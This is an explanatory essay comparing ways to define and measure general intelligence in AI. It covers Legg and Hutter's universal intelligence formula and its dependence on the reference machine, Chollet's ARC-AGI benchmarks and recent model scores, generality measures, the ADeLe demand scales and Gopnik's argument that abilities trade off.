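A firm choosing between two models can weight the tests to match its own work. A measure of general intelligence has no particular work to match, so whoever designs it needs some other reason to count one task more than another.

### Adding up every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence have in common and concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent can be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. The environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. Guessing one head is best if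 the coins are fair, but an intelligent player would notice if they were biased and change strategy.

Their formula for the intelligence of an agent *π* is

*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

The sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K*, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. This length depends on the computer that runs the program, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.

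Suppose that only three environments existed:

| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | Simple learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the one button that pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted sum** | | | **0.300** | **0.076** |

The simple learner scores higher, although it can't play chess. Legg and Hutter think this is the right result for a machine like IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else. However, the weights shrink so fast as environments take longer to describe that most of what people care about also counts for almost nothing. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe has a weight below 10^−30, and a realistic hospital would take far more bits. Legg and Hutter accept that people might not score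 much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so some must count for more. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation of the data is the best guess. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits all four numbers but continues with 58, which would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

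*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. The objection has some force because, even if simple explanations are usually the best guesses, it doesn't follow that doing well in a simple world should count for more than doing well in a complicated one.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires trying all the shorter ones, but some of them run forever, and no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is impossible to compute for the same reason.

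Researchers can still estimate the score by sampling. If they generate programs by flipping a coin for each bit, a program of *n* bits has probability 2^−*n* of appearing, so short programs appear more often and a plain average over the samples has roughly the right weights. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a prototype that used random programs in a minimal programming language, and tried it on several learning algorithms. The prototype could rank simple algorithms, but a random short program is very unlikely to produce anything like chess, so this kind of test gives little information about performance on difficult tasks.

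### A different computer gives a different ranking

In the example with three environments, suppose the reference machine has chess built in. Describing chess now takes one bit, while the two button games take 11 and 12 bits. The chess program scores 0.500 and the simple learner 0.0006, although neither agent has changed. Program lengths on two machines can differ by only a limited amount, because a fixed program can make one machine imitate the other. But even the 9-bit difference in this example changes a weight by a factor of 512.

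Hutter later showed with Leike how bad this problem can get, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They take any behaviour that a computer can carry out, such as doing nothing, and describe an environment that acts normally as long as the agent sticks to this behaviour, but never gives it any reward again once it does anything else. If the reference machine gives this environment most of the weight, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can. A similar construction can make AIXI score close to zero.

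Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between two simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and the proof doesn't contradict this. But it does mean someone has to specify which machines are natural, and nobody has found a satisfactory way to do so. One attempt defined a machine's simplicity by how easily other machines can imitate it, but the equations had no solution. Another proposal allows only machines that can imitate some ordinary machine, and be imitated by it, using short programs. Leike and Hutter point out that someone would still have to choose the ordinary machine.

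### Learning a lot from a little

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to measuring intelligence by skill at all. A developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data, or by writing the solution into the program. Chollet instead defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Much simplified, the formula is

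intelligence = average over tasks of [weight × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)].

The difficulty of generalising is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same new game. Both start with 100 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 20 units of practice and the other 500. The first uses 120 units in total and the second 600, so the first is five times as intelligent on this task. Chollet measures these quantities with the same kind of program length that Legg and Hutter use, so nobody can calculate this score exactly either.

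Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, avoids the calculation by trying to hold prior knowledge and experience fixed. The puzzles need only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as recognising objects and counting, and each comes with a few worked examples. In a simple puzzle of this type, the answer is a single square in the colour of the biggest shape, and the solver has to work out that rule from the examples. The first example is a black grid with a red shape of three squares and a blue shape of five, and the answer is a blue square. The second has a green shape of six squares and a yellow shape of two, and the answer is a green square. The test grid has a red shape of four squares, a yellow shape of seven and a blue shape of two, so the answer is a yellow square.

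ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has more complex puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The agent gets only a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of legal moves, and has to work out what the objects are, what the moves do and how to win (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number taken by people who are new to the game. An agent scores 100 per cent if it finishes every level in no more actions than they took.

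Scores have risen quickly. In a 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, the best of 1,455 teams scored 24 per cent, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025*. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, put the cost of the winning entries at $0.20 per puzzle. The 2026 winner scored 91.25 per cent, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The leading companies' models do even better. These scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal's report:

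| Model, 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard scaffold | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The last two columns differ in what the model retains between moves. With the standard scaffold, it retains only the notes it saves. The provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of these two features on GPT-5.6. The model's low score had puzzled OpenAI because GPT-5.6 had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5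 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

A model that loses its reasoning after every move may fail for reasons unrelated to how fast it learns. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. The adapter scores are therefore better evidence of what the models can do. But which of the two newest models scores higher depends on the scaffold. Fable 5.2 leads with the standard one, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter.

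GPT-6 Astra scored higher with the adapter than with the standard scaffold, and its full run cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. With the standard scaffold, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent and cut the cost from $48,000 to $26,000, because the model finished games in fewer moves. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost against score because the foundation counts efficient use of resources as part of intelligence.

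### Fast learning or long practice?

High scores could mean that models have become efficient learners, as Chollet's definition requires, or that developers have trained them for this kind of test.

There is good evidence that the models learn during the games. The games behind the official scores are hidden, so a model can't have memorised them. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to plan moves. Contestants have achieved something similar with a much smaller budget. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an openly available model. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics card. Its agents test guesses about a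 game with short bursts of moves and write the confirmed and rejected rules to files. Its training didn't use the test games.

There are also signs that models have been trained on puzzles like those in the test. When ARC Prize (2025) tested a Gemini model, the model's written reasoning used the benchmark's usual code of numbers for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. Its training data probably included ARC puzzles. Developers can also generate any number of similar puzzles without copying a hidden one. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That model is far too small to be a general assistant, yet its score is higher than the winning score in 2025.

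Built-in knowledge can also help a program solve puzzles. Case and Danger wrote a program that has no neural network but has built-in core knowledge about shapes and patterns (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*). It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. By Chollet's definition, this knowledge counts against the program because they put it there.

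GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which also suggests that skill at one format doesn't carry over easily to another. The scaffold explains some of the low score but probably not all of it, since tripling 7.8 per cent would still give only about 23 per cent. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent with the standard scaffold. Outsiders can't tell how much of this gain came from training on similar games.

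Even a perfect score can't show how intelligent a model is by Chollet's definition, because ARC-AGI-3 counts the moves a model makes in a game but not the experience it had before. A person who has played a few hundred games and a model that has practised on a million could need the same number of moves and get the same score, but the person would be far more efficient by Chollet's formula. To measure that efficiency, testers would need to know what each model trained on, and companies rarely disclose it.

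ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It uses each version of its test to find what models still lack, and doesn't treat any version as final. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether models can invent new ideas. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a score of 100 per cent means something different on each version.

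### Generality in place of intelligence

*On the Measure of a Model*, from November 2025, argues against trying to measure intelligence at all. It identifies three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a good model does well on many kinds of task (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent them all (stability), and that a real inner property explains the results (realism). It argues that only generality is needed.

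The paper illustrates this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three sports. The second assumes that handball and badminton represent the rest, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence", but the sports make incompatible demands. The example shows that an engineer can aim for broad ability without believing in a general factor, but it doesn't show that no such factor exists, because the incompatible demands are a premise of the example.

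The paper defines a model's generality as its average performance over tasks:

generality = Σ *Q*(*t*) × performance on task *t*,

where *Q*(*t*) is the probability of meeting task *t*. These probabilities are weights under another name. They are easier to justify than Legg and Hutter's if they describe what a particular person or company will ask for. The paper also derives a result from learning theory that measuring performance on *n* tasks instead of one makes predictions about new tasks more reliable by a factor of about √*n*. With 100 tasks, the possible error shrinks to about a tenth. This holds only if the new tasks come from the same distribution *Q*.

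Two models can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. The paper therefore also measures how widely a model's successes spread over the range of difficulty, and treats a small spread as a sign of generality. This means a weaker model can score as more general than a stronger one. Suppose Model A solves every task up to difficulty 1, Model B solves every task up to difficulty 4, and both fail at anything harder. By the paper's formula, B's successes have eight times the spread, so A is eight times as general, although B can do everything A can and more. The measure makes sense only alongside a measure of ability, so two numbers are needed.

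### Rating what each question demands

Relating success to difficulty works better with several kinds of difficulty. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) did this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). They wrote rules for rating a question on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of particular subjects, and how unusual the question is. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A language model applied the rules to about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks.

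The researchers find a model's level on a scale from how its success rate falls as the demand rises. Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of questions correctly at reasoning level 2, 80 per cent at level 3, 45 per cent at level 4 and 10 per cent at level 5. Its reasoning ability is about 3.9, the level at which its success rate falls to 50 per cent. Repeating this for the other scales gives a profile. Unlike an average score, the profile doesn't fall just because someone adds harder questions to the test.

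The ratings also show which abilities a benchmark tests. One set of civil service exam questions is often used to test logical reasoning, but it also depends heavily on specialised knowledge, so a model that reasons well could still fail it.

Zhou and colleagues then used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer each new question correctly. For models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, the predictions were right about 88 per cent of the time. This accuracy has to be judged against how often the models succeed, since always predicting success for a model that gets 80 per cent of questions right would be correct 80 per cent of the time. But the method did better than predictions from the text of the questions alone, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of task. An overall score can't be used to make such predictions, because it gives the same chance of success for every question.

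ADeLe never adds its scores for reasoning and knowledge together, so nobody has to decide how much one is worth compared with the other. It still depends on which 18 scales were chosen, and none of them covers abilities the benchmarks don't test, such as learning over several months.

### Abilities that trade off against one another

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that there is no such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial. In Gopnik's view, minds have different abilities that conflict. The main example is exploring, or trying many possibilities to find out how the world works, which conflicts with exploiting, or using what one already knows to get results. Children are better at exploring and adults at exploiting.

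Lucas, Bridgers, Griffiths and Gopnik tested this in 2014 with a machine that lit up when certain blocks were on it. In one condition, the evidence suggested that the machine lit up only when two particular blocks were on it together. Four-year-olds often worked this out, while adults tended to keep the more usual assumption that a single block was enough. The adults' greater knowledge of how machines normally work made them worse at learning about an unusual one.

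An example in Legg and Hutter's paper illustrates the conflict. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points per turn and keeps doing it. Another explores for 80 turns, earning 0.2 per turn on average, and then earns 1 point every turn. The first leads by 90 points to 36 after 100 turns, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. The second overtakes the first after turn 640, so which agent counts as more intelligent depends on when the test ends. Legg and Hutter deal with this by limiting the total reward in each environment. How much early and late rewards count then depends on the environment, so the choice of environments determines how much the measure favors patience.

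Gopnik's argument is strongest when a mind's time and resources are fixed. It doesn't rule out an agent that explores better than children and exploits better than adults, perhaps because it has more computing power or can tell when to switch between the two. The positive correlations between people's test scores don't directly contradict her argument. Someone can be better than others at two things and still face a trade-off between them, just as a richer family can have both a bigger house and a better car than its neighbours and still have to choose which to spend more on.

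### Which tasks should count?

One way to avoid weights would be to call one agent more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that this rule can't rank agents if every computable environment counts, because for any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the first for what it does and punishes the second. A useful definition therefore has to leave some environments out or give them less weight.

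The proposals make this choice in different ways:

| Proposal | Tasks that count | Weights | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Everything a computer can simulate | Halved for each extra bit of description | Occam's razor |
| Chollet's definition | In practice, puzzles that need only core knowledge | Value of the task, adjusted for knowledge and practice | A fair comparison with people |
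| Generality | Whatever the model will face | Probability of each task | Usefulness |
| ADeLe | Questions from existing benchmarks | None, since the scales stay separate | Prediction and explanation |
| Gopnik's view | Depends on the creature and its stage of life | No single set is right | Abilities conflict |

Universal intelligence comes closest to a neutral choice, since it includes every task and favours no species. But its weights depend on the reference machine, and a task's simplicity is a poor guide to how much it matters. Chollet's choice is easier to defend for comparing machines with people, because people can learn these games quickly. It would be a strange choice for comparing machines at, say, chemistry, where built-in knowledge is an advantage and there is no reason to subtract it.

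The probabilities in the generality formula have the clearest justification, because one can check them against records of what people ask a model to do. But they give a different number for every user, and the numbers change when people find new uses. An average over all paid work, for example, would interest an economist but give almost no weight to proving famous theorems, since so few people do that for a living.
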